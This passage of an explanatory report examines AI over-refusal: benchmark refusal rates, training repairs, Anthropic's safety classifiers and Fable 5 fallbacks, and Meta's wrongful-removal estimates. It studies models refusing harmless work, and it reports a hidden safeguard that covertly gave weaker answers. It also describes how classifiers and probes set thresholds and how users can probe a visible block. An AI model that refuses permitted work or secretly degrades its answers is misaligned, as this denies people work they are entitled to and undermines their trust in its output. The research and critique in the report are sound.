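- The *dual-use* version, useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm, targets a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of controlled agents.

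The researchers used public databases and official risk lists to determine which version was which. In May 2026 they ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models, always with the same short instruction to act as a helpful research assistant. Panels of other language models classified the responses, and no panel included a model from the company whose model it was judging. A response counted as a strict refusal if the model declined outright or deflected the task.

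On identical prompts, strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A separate control set contained 15 prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse, because they explicitly asked for help making something more harmful and gave no medical or defensive purpose. Seven models refused these every time, while Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused one of 75 attempts.

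| Model | Harmless | Borderline | Dual-use | All 141 prompts | 15 control prompts | Youden's *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 100% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 100% | 0.79 |
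| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 96.0% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.00 |

The last column gives *Youden's J*, which shows why a raw refusal rate misranks the models. *J* is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. It equals 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no harmless ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often. On the ROC plot, it is the height of the model's point above the random-guessing diagonal. Kimi refused the most but hardly distinguished a human protein from a toxin. Grok 4.20, made by xAI, ranked first by *J* but seventh by refusals.

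Anthropic's models show the same pattern across versions. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Opus 4.7 refused 23 more prompts, 21 of them harmless, and *J* fell by 65%. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression, since detection did not improve. But the older versions already refused every dual-use prompt, so the test could not show an improvement there. If Anthropic tightened its safeguards to stop requests more devious than these, the test could measure the extra refusals of harmless prompts but not any improvement in stopping the more devious ones.

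*J* also depends on which refusals count as correct. A binder for a toxin might be the starting point for an antidote, and the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research. Weidener and colleagues concede that they cannot tell without expert assessment whether refusals of the borderline and dual-use prompts were justified. Counting only refusals of the 15 control prompts as correct raises Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from eighth place to second, with a *J* of 0.92, and leaves Grok in first place.

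Not all the refusals come from the models themselves. For Anthropic's four models, the company's interface returned every refusal of a control prompt as filtered content, and 99.8% of their strict refusals in the main test had the same recorded reason, safety policy. The researchers therefore interpret the result as measuring the whole service, which may include a safety classifier. Even when the target was a harmless human protein, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict its structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. This suggests a policy against tasks whose output someone could use directly, though the researchers did not reword the prompts to rule out a keyword filter.

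In a smaller trial with five models, changing the opening instruction shifted refusal rates by less than seven percentage points for Anthropic's two models and by 27 to 87 points for the three from other companies. The larger shifts occurred mostly when the instruction was to refuse if in doubt.

A test with different biology prompts found much less over-refusal. *BioTIER* (2026) introduced a set of prompts that separates dangerous biology questions from harmless ones. The developers of a model called Beam ran 13 models on this set, and each answered at least 97% of the harmless prompts (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The two results are compatible because the models and tasks differ. But a company that wanted to advertise a low over-refusal rate, or a critic who wanted to show a high one, could choose a test that gave that result.

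### Answers between refusal and compliance

*OR-Bench* calls refusal "a false binary". A model asked about a risky drug combination can withhold the doses and still explain the danger. In the RefusalBench results, 9 of 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but gave hedged, partial help with at least 10% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so for 64% of the prompts. Such an answer may be a sensible compromise or a dangerous protocol with a disclaimer, and counting refusals doesn't distinguish between the two.

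Developers use the term *safe completion* for an answer that is as helpful as it can be without giving dangerous detail. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) notes that such an answer may begin with a refusal and continue constructively, which OR-Bench would count as a refusal. Health-ORSC-Bench measures both over-refusal and safe completion. To build it, Zhang and colleagues had a language model rewrite 2,306 harmful health prompts into harmless ones, and kept each new prompt if at least four of seven moderator models judged it not harmful. They gave the resulting 31,920 prompts to 30 models.

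On a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts, GPT-5 refused 66.8%, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 50.1% and Alibaba's Qwen-Max refused 0.1%. Qwen-Max gave a partial or full answer to about 70% of the prompts. Meditron-7B, a medical model, refused only 6.9% but gave a useful answer less than 10% of the time, so a low refusal rate does not necessarily mean that a model is helpful.

GPT-5 oddly had both a high refusal rate and a high rate of safe completion, probably because of the counting method. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases and used a separate model to judge helpfulness, so an answer that opened with an apology and then helped could count as both a refusal and a safe completion. If so, the 66.8% refusal rate overstates how often GPT-5 left people without an answer.

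The hard subset also exaggerates both everyday refusal rates and the differences between models, because it contains only prompts that at least ten of the same 30 models had refused. Some of its prompts may deserve a refusal. One asks for a scheme for "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story", which reads like a request to make images of a patient's skin support a false diagnosis. Fifteen models refused it, and the benchmark counts those refusals as errors. Human annotators checked the researchers' categories for a sample of the original harmful prompts, but the moderator models decided by vote which rewritten prompts were harmless.

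### Longer conversations

People often explain what they are doing before they ask a sensitive question. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use that context. They wrote 30 scenarios, such as a course on ethics or a world with magic, and 20 prompts for each. Every prompt is harmless within its scenario, but many would look harmful alone. Human evaluators read the responses of four models.

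Models that did well on single questions did much worse in the multi-turn scenarios. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused only 3.9% of the safe prompts in the researchers' single-question test. In the scenarios, it fully complied with 70% of prompts over the first five turns and 56% over all twenty. Full compliance by Qwen2-VL, the most cautious of the four models, fell from just under 40% to 27%.

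The decline has at least two possible causes. A model's earlier responses become part of its context, so one unnecessary refusal may make the next more likely. The other possible cause is that the researchers supplied the scenario only at the first turn. After that, the model received the new prompt and up to four of its own latest responses. By the tenth turn, it might have had no clear sign that the conversation was about an imaginary world, and refusing a question about assassination would then be reasonable. A chat service normally keeps the user's earlier messages, so these figures may overstate the problem in ordinary use.

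### Repairs to the training

The most obvious way to reduce over-refusal is to add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data. The FalseReject dataset, released in 2025, contains such prompts across 44 safety categories and is used to train models to reason about a request before answering. *BioTIER* credits it with reducing over-refusal without weakening safety. Examples without such reasoning are less reliable. When Lu and colleagues added XSTest's safe prompts to ordinary safety training, the share of OR-Bench prompts that Llama-3-8B answered stayed at 59%.

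The paper's own method, contrastive refinement, uses the same look-alikes before ordinary safety training. It trains the model on 250 harmless look-alikes and 500 harmful prompts to push its internal representations of the two groups apart. Because these representations are then less similar, training the model to refuse to help kill a person has less effect on how it responds to requests about killing a process.

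Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, changed the refusals in the training data instead of the prompts. These refusals typically open with a stock apology and then explain why the request is harmful. Kim and Kim suspected that the identical apologies taught models to associate refusing with particular words in a request, whatever their meaning, so they deleted the apologies and kept the explanations. A Llama model trained on the full refusals would not explain how to blow up a balloon. The version trained on explanations alone gave instructions for the balloon and still warned against blowing up a house.

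The table compares these repairs with ordinary safety training. It also includes Wang and colleagues' method, which weakens the oversensitive attention heads while the model runs, without retraining.

| Repair | Model | Harmless prompts refused, before → after | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive refinement | Llama-3-8B | 41% → 15% | 7% → 9% |
| Contrastive refinement | Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 29% | 5% → 6% |
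| Explanations without apologies | Llama-3.1-8B | 61% → 29% | 2% → 6% |
| Explanations without apologies | Mistral-7B | 51% → 25% | 0% → 6% |
| Damped attention heads | Llama-3-8B | 41% → 14% | 7% → 10% |
| Damped attention heads | Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 13% | 5% → 8% |

The rows for explanations use XSTest and a set of malicious instructions, while the others use OR-Bench and five sets of harmful prompts, so readers cannot use the table to rank Kim and Kim's method against the rest. On another set of harmful prompts, Kim and Kim's Llama model gave unsafe answers 2% of the time both before and after the change. All three repairs cut over-refusal by at least half but led to slightly more unsafe answers. Contrastive refinement also reduced Llama-3-8B's general knowledge somewhat, lowering its score on one science test from 45% to 39%.

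Whether contrastive refinement is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. For Llama-3-8B, it prevents 26 refusals per 100 harmless look-alikes but adds two unsafe answers per 100 harmful prompts. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, the method is worthwhile unless an unsafe answer is more than 13 times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless prompt. If look-alikes are ten times as common, the threshold rises to 130, though giving instructions for making a nerve gas may be more than 130 times as bad.

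Some repairs for over-refusal weaken safety much more than others. Yuan and colleagues tried reducing the weight of trigger words such as "bomb" while a model was running. Llama-2-13B then complied with 96.4% of safe prompts, up from 86.8%, but its compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 28.5% to 44.0%. This is close to loosening the threshold for refusal. Having a language model rephrase the question first worked better, raising compliance with safe prompts to 97.5% and with unsafe ones to only 32.0%.

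These experiments all used models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, which are very small by the standards of commercial services. None shows how the repairs would work on a large model with a separate safety classifier. Retraining the model will not help if the classifier blocks the Python question.

### From test prompts to real users

A refusal rate gives every refusal equal weight, but their consequences differ. The programmer with the stuck process can find the command elsewhere in a minute. A refusal may be far more serious in the 60 medical scenarios of *IatroBench* (2026), which include controls. In one scenario, a layperson asks for a schedule for gradually stopping benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, and the prompt describes why the usual advice is not an option. A refusal leaves the risk of withdrawal seizures unaddressed. Ten of the scenarios are emergencies in which minutes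 matter.

Refusals can also add up in automated research pipelines, where a refusal at any step ends the whole run, as Weidener and colleagues note. If a model refused 5% of harmless steps at random, a ten-step pipeline would fail about 40% of the time.

The tests differ in who decides what is harmless. XSTest relied on the judgement of its writers, OR-Bench and Health-ORSC-Bench on votes by other models, RefusalBench on official lists, and IatroBench on a single physician working from clinical guidelines. A developer may disagree with any of these judgements, or may agree that a prompt is probably harmless and still block it as a deliberate safety margin. The tests count such a refusal the same way as one caused by misunderstanding the word "kill", although only the second is a mistake by the developer's own standards.

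A test also cannot measure how often people send such prompts, because its designers chose prompts that were likely to cause trouble. If one health question in a thousand resembled the hard prompts in Health-ORSC-Bench, GPT-5's refusal rate of 66.8% would produce one unnecessary refusal in about 1,500 questions. If one question in ten resembled them, the figure would be one in 15. Only measurements of live traffic can show which figure is closer to the actual rate.

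## Measurements on the live traffic of AI models

A company that runs an AI service can count how often its software stops real users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several such counts for its safety classifiers. In the summer of 2026, the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 led to a public argument about how many harmless requests a company may block on purpose.

### How the classifiers work

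Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, added two classifiers to a Claude model. The input classifier reads the user's request before the model answers, and the output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off once the estimate crosses a threshold. The user then loses the rest of the answer, even if it would have been harmless.

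Both classifiers are language models trained on artificial examples. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they called a constitution, and had another model generate requests and answers of each kind. For the chemical-weapons classifiers, the permitted list included high-school chemistry and common medications, while the forbidden list included purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues considered the permitted list essential for limiting over-refusal.

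The researchers set the thresholds by capping the false positive rate and catching as many harmful attempts as they could within that cap, as in the Neyman–Pearson approach. The classifiers were allowed to raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On OR-Bench, whose prompts sound harmful but are not, the limit was five points, so the researchers were willing to accept ten times as many extra refusals for people whose harmless questions sound suspicious.

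An early prototype, which the team built to miss as little as possible, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. After the team expanded the permitted list, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds, a version that still covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74%. The version for chemical weapons alone raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. With so few refusals, chance alone could have moved the result by nearly 0.2 points either way. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

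A refusal rate includes justified refusals as well as wrongful ones, so it is only an upper limit on the share of traffic that the system wrongly blocks. If fewer than one conversation in a thousand really sought help with chemical weapons, most of the 19 extra refusals were wrongful. The refusal rate does not measure how many harmful requests got through.

### Checking suspicious requests twice

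Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a system with two stages. The first is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of numbers that the model already computes while writing its answer. The probe costs almost nothing to run, so it can monitor every exchange. During training, the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one alarming word would be less likely to trigger it. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a separate language model reads the request and answer together, and the system combines the two scores:

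$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The system refuses only if the combined score is too high. If the probe raises a false alarm and the second stage corrects it, the company pays for a little extra computing and the user still gets an answer. The probe's threshold can therefore be much stricter than if the probe triggered refusals directly.

From December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment, in which it scored real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. The second stage therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges the probe escalated.

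Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the earlier figure was an increase per conversation and came from classifiers for chemical weapons alone. The two figures suggest that refusals fell by almost nine-tenths, while the paper's comparison of four systems shows a smaller improvement.

| System | Production traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the oldest system |
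|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system refused about a third less traffic than the oldest one, but more than either of the other two. It was also the hardest of the four to misuse and by far the cheapest. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so even if the average rate is low, the rate for scientists may be higher.

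### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. It released Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and Claude Fable 5 to the public with a broader set of classifiers. These classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model).

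When a request to Fable 5 was flagged, the service usually passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, instead of refusing it. The chat app told the user about this switch, called a *fallback*. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), developers who connected their own software to Fable received a refusal with a reason unless they had turned fallback on.

Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained two months later that the model had launched with almost all biology questions deliberately blocked. The overall rate could still be low because most sessions have nothing to do with biology.

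The day after Fable 5 launched, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and was switched to Opus 4.8. By the time the newsletter published *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the same question received a normal answer. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". According to the system card, the model itself very rarely over-refused in several other areas of Anthropic's usage policy, so a test of the model without its classifiers would have missed most of what users complained about.

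Anthropic gave two reasons for blocking so much. The first was the damage that misuse could do. In a test on the type of virus used to deliver gene therapies, Mythos 5 outperformed specialized protein software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the virus's outer shell. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for creating novel biological weapons, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. The second reason was that legitimate and dangerous work can look alike. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

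The other reason Anthropic gave was that refining the classifiers first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Fallback strengthens this argument, because a biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 received the answer that Anthropic's best public model would have given the day before. The early launch therefore helped people in other fields without making that biologist worse off. The argument is weaker for developers who received a refusal and for anyone who lost access to the better model in the middle of a long task.

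Neither reason justifies blocking the protein question by itself. The answer is in any school textbook, so the block prevented no harm. Anthropic can defend the block only by arguing that its classifier could not yet let such questions through without also letting through some dangerous ones. On this account, the block resulted from both a weak detector and a deliberately strict threshold.

The policy hindered biologists most. As late as August, Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, although it considered biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good. The classifiers also hindered security researchers by blocking requests to find vulnerabilities, which defenders have to find before they can fix them. Anthropic acknowledged that such requests could be defensive but blocked them because it could not tell who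 was asking.

### The hidden limits on AI development

The system card also described a safeguard hidden from users. When Fable 5 detected a request related to cutting-edge AI development, such as building infrastructure to train a large language model, it would deliberately give a weaker answer. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The company was worried about speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards.

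AI researchers objected within hours, and late on June 10 Anthropic announced that it would replace the hidden limits with visible fallbacks to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said that an invisible safeguard could be narrower, which had allowed the company to launch quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

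The claim that hidden safeguards can be narrower is plausible. Someone who sees a block can reword the request and try again, gradually learning which requests the classifier blocks. To make this harder, a developer can block a wide band of harmless requests around the dangerous ones. Users who don't know when they have been flagged can't learn the boundary this way, so the developer can block a much narrower band.

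Each mistake does more damage when the safeguard is hidden. An engineer who sees a fallback can consult another model or a colleague, while one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may build a training run on it. A hidden safeguard that wrongly affects a tenth as many people as a visible one is still worse overall if each of its mistakes does more than ten times the harm.

People whom the classifier never flags are also worse off, because they cannot know whether a poor answer reflects the model's limits or a deliberate intervention. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that a model that silently becomes less intelligent is "categorically misaligned". Other critics feared that academic researchers could no longer test the model reliably. Users also rarely complain about mistakes they cannot see, so outsiders would have had no good way to check Anthropic's statement that false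 positives were very rare.

Some objections were about the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, increasing the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the policy would hinder people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Making the fallbacks visible did not answer these criticisms. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

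An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that the reversal might also mean more false positives for users while the company refined the classifiers. One would expect this if a visible safeguard needs a wider safety margin.

### Suspension and return

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). American users lost access to the model for nearly three weeks, although the order did not apply to them.

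The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an improved cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic warned that this classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

Anthropic also said it had made the safety margin around harmful and ambiguous cybersecurity requests much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin catches more harmful requests, and it also acts as a buffer, because someone who gets just past the boundary still reaches only harmless material. The buffer works only if the company and the government tolerate small breaches. By Anthropic's account, the behaviour its new classifier targeted was routine defensive work, yet the company blocked it while working closely with the government. If every breach leads to a wider margin, the classifiers will gradually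 block more ordinary work, as happened here with coding.

After the July return, some users insisted that the model had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside tester found the reason in a day. The model was unchanged, but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had promised to notify users, but this did not prevent the confusion. In Claude Code, its programming tool, the switch appeared in a separate log and not in the answer, so only users who checked the log would see it.

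### The August retraining and later versions

On August 7, Anthropic announced that a new classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Anthropic had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

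Anthropic removed most biology fallbacks within two months of the launch. The company said that the classifier had become better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones and would still generally trigger on harmful requests and dual-use research, but it did not say how often the classifier missed them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from a looser threshold.

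The 85% reduction is also an average across different kinds of users. If patients and students had triggered 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks, and professional researchers the other 15, an update that eliminated all the fallbacks for patients and students but none for researchers would produce the same reduction. Anthropic did not publish a breakdown by type of user, but it kept blocking virology and toxicology, so professionals probably gained much less than other users.

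Claude Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented it as a step towards addressing complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.1提供開始 セーフガード誤介入が大幅減* (2026), from the Japanese trade site GameBusiness.jp, reported a large drop in mistaken interventions. Fable 5.1 still blocked some high-risk work in cybersecurity and scientific research.

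This release also gave outsiders a clearer measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so a difference between their scores can be attributed to the safeguards, apart from random variation. Paddo points out that in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards, although paddo says the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

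The two-model arrangement continued with Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable kept strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields could apply for Mythos through verification programmes. A temporary block on professional biology had become a lasting division between the public and approved users.

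### What outside testers measured

Independent testers encountered Fable 5's classifiers while trying to measure the model's abilities. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected their results from before the June suspension. The testers chose difficult tasks, many of them scientific, so the results don't represent ordinary traffic. But they used the service as customers would, so their figures reflect the effects of the classifiers as well as the model.

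Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. The company counted Opus's answers toward Fable's score. The combined system ranked first with 64.9, so customers who used fallback still had the highest-scoring option on that index.

Another tester, Vals AI, scored Fable twice, once counting the answers from Opus 4.8 and once counting every refusal as a failure.

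| Test | With answers from Opus 4.8 | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, an overall measure of economically useful work | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. A refused question can lower the second score only if Opus 4.8 answered it correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. The overall index fell by only 0.22 points. Vals AI also reported refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. The refusals would matter to a laboratory, but a company choosing a model for general office work could reasonably ignore them.

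Agents' Last Exam, a test of long, multi-step tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. The classifiers often flagged scientific work and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The success rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable completed alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. This 5.2-point difference does not reliably measure how much the switch lowered the success rate, because the flagged tasks may have been harder to begin with. Running the same flagged tasks on Mythos 5 would have settled this, but Anthropic had not released that model publicly.

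The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests of abstract reasoning because Anthropic had begun keeping all prompts for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions. Anthropic had introduced this rule partly to help it find and reduce false positives, but the rule also left outsiders without an independent test.

Published scores also become outdated quickly. Anthropic can retune a classifier at any time, as it did in July and August, so the June figures describe safeguards it has since changed. The Batch adds that a score measured without the classifiers would not help customers either, because it would describe a model the public cannot use.

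### Why the unit matters

The figures for Anthropic's models range from 0.05% to more than a third, partly because each study counted something different.

| Measurement | What counts as one case | Share stopped or rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical-weapons classifiers, January 2025 | A conversation | 0.38 points more than without them |
| Two-stage system, December 2025 | A request | 0.05% |
| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | A session | Under 5% |
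| Fable 5, Artificial Analysis | A test task | About 8% |
| Fable 5, Agents' Last Exam | A long task | About 35% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | An exam question | At least 37.6% |

Even a low rate of wrongful blocks can affect heavy users. A programmer who sends 40 harmless requests each working day sends 2,000 in ten weeks. At a rate of 0.05%, they would expect one block on average in that time, and would have a 63% chance of at least one if the blocks are independent. Most people would find that a small nuisance, but the same rate would be intolerable if the system closed accounts instead of refusing single requests.

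Sessions and tasks combine many requests in the same way. If every Fable 5 session contained 20 requests and 5% of sessions had a fallback, the rate per request could range from 0.25% (one fallback in each affected session) to 5% (a fallback on every request in those sessions). At the lower rate, an automated agent that sends 170 requests per task would have at least one fallback in about 35% of its tasks, assuming the fallbacks are independent. A classifier that rarely interrupts chats can therefore interrupt about a third of long automated jobs, even if those jobs are no more suspicious than the chats. In Agents' Last Exam, the scientific subject matter of many tasks probably also contributed to the fallbacks.

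Wrongful blocks are concentrated among people whose work resembles what the classifier is designed to detect. Suppose toxicologists send one in every 2,500 requests, and the classifier wrongly blocks all of them, along with one in 10,000 of everyone else's. Blocked requests from toxicologists then make up 0.04% of all traffic, and those from everyone else about 0.01%. The company can truthfully report a wrongful block rate of 0.05%, even though toxicologists cannot use the product for their work. A classifier that spreads its mistakes evenly across users could have the same rate and barely inconvenience anyone.

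Separate rates for each subject would distinguish the two cases. So would the share of users blocked at least once in a month, together with the number of blocks among the worst-affected users. A developer can calculate all of these from its own logs, but outsiders can only approximate them with test prompts, as Vals AI did for biology and cybersecurity.

Live traffic also changes in response to enforcement. A biologist who keeps getting the weaker model may stop asking Fable about biology or move to a competitor, and those requests disappear from the count. Fallbacks would then drop as a share of traffic even though the classifier had not improved. A shadow deployment avoids this problem because users never notice the classifier, but it cannot show how many would have left.

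## How often platforms remove posts and accounts wrongly

A count of blocked requests includes both justified and wrongful blocks. To separate them, a company can have people judge a random sample of its enforcement decisions again. The share of removals that these reviewers uphold is an estimate of the system's precision. Social media platforms can do this readily because they can usually keep a copy of what they removed.

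### What a random re-review needs

Every removal must have a known chance of entering the sample. Appealed cases don't qualify, because users decide whether to appeal. The sample can be fairly small. If judges uphold a share *p* of *n* sampled removals, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If reviewers uphold 910 of a random sample of 1,000 removals, the estimated precision is 91%, give or take 1.8 percentage points. That margin is the same whether the platform removed a million posts or a billion. Reaching it separately for each of the EU's 24 official languages would take about 24,000 cases.

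The judges also need an agreed rule, because the results depend on how they apply it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, samples content to estimate the *prevalence* of violations, meaning how much of what people view breaks its rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) show that its estimate for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. Even with a stable rule, a re-review tests only whether a removal followed the rule, so removals that followed a bad rule still count as correct.

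Finally, the judges should be independent of whoever made the first decision. Careless slips by judges usually make a precise system look worse than it is. If the true precision is 91% and judges mislabel 5% of cases at random, they will uphold only 87% of removals. Shared misunderstandings make a system look better than it is, because a judge who misreads a joke as a threat, as the first reviewer did, will uphold the wrongful removal. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company may have two people label a case and a third settle disagreements. This catches slips, but not mistakes that all three would make.

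Outsiders can rarely check whether platforms removed posts correctly. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to send a statement of reasons to a public database whenever they restrict content. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected 630 million of these statements from the eight largest social platforms for the second half of 2025. The statements describe each decision but do not identify the post, so researchers cannot use them to judge whether the decision was right. The main published estimates therefore come from the companies themselves.

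### Meta's estimates

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would remove less content and try to make fewer mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeat the estimate behind that decision, which was that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. The estimate excluded large spam attacks. Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day that month, but without the exact number, the number of mistakes is unclear. Two million removals a day would mean 200,000 to 400,000 daily mistakes, and eight million would mean 800,000 to 1.6 million.

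Meta reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis. Neither figure shows whether decisions became more accurate, because Meta had become less active in looking for less severe violations and relied more on user reports. A platform that removes half as many posts with the same accuracy will make half as many wrongful removals. Social Media Today raised this objection, noting that Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment had fallen by 20%.

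Later in 2025, Meta began publishing global precision, which does account for the number of removals. The table shows these precision figures as error rates. The last row comes from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| Period | Share that was mistaken | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10–20% | Removals, excluding large spam attacks |
| July–September 2025 | Under 10% on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | Removals |
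| July–September 2025 | Under 0.1% | All content on both platforms |
| End of June 2026 | About 9% on Facebook, about 8% on Instagram | Removals |

The two figures for mid-2025 describe the same mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) say that users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in those three months and that Meta removed less than 1% of them. The 0.1% is close to the false positive rate because nearly all content is harmless. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that Meta still counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Together that is about 570,000 a day.

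Spam can dominate a platform's average precision. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) says that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter, but on fewer than ten million pieces of content for violence and incitement. Suppose Facebook removed 300 million pieces of spam with 95% precision and ten million supposed threats with 60% precision. Overall precision would be 94%, even though four in ten removals for threats would be mistakes. Meta therefore measures precision separately for each kind of violation before adding up its mistakes, but the differences aren't visible in the headline figure. If that figure includes the spam attacks that the December 2024 estimate left out, some of the apparent improvement may come from the change in what Meta counted.

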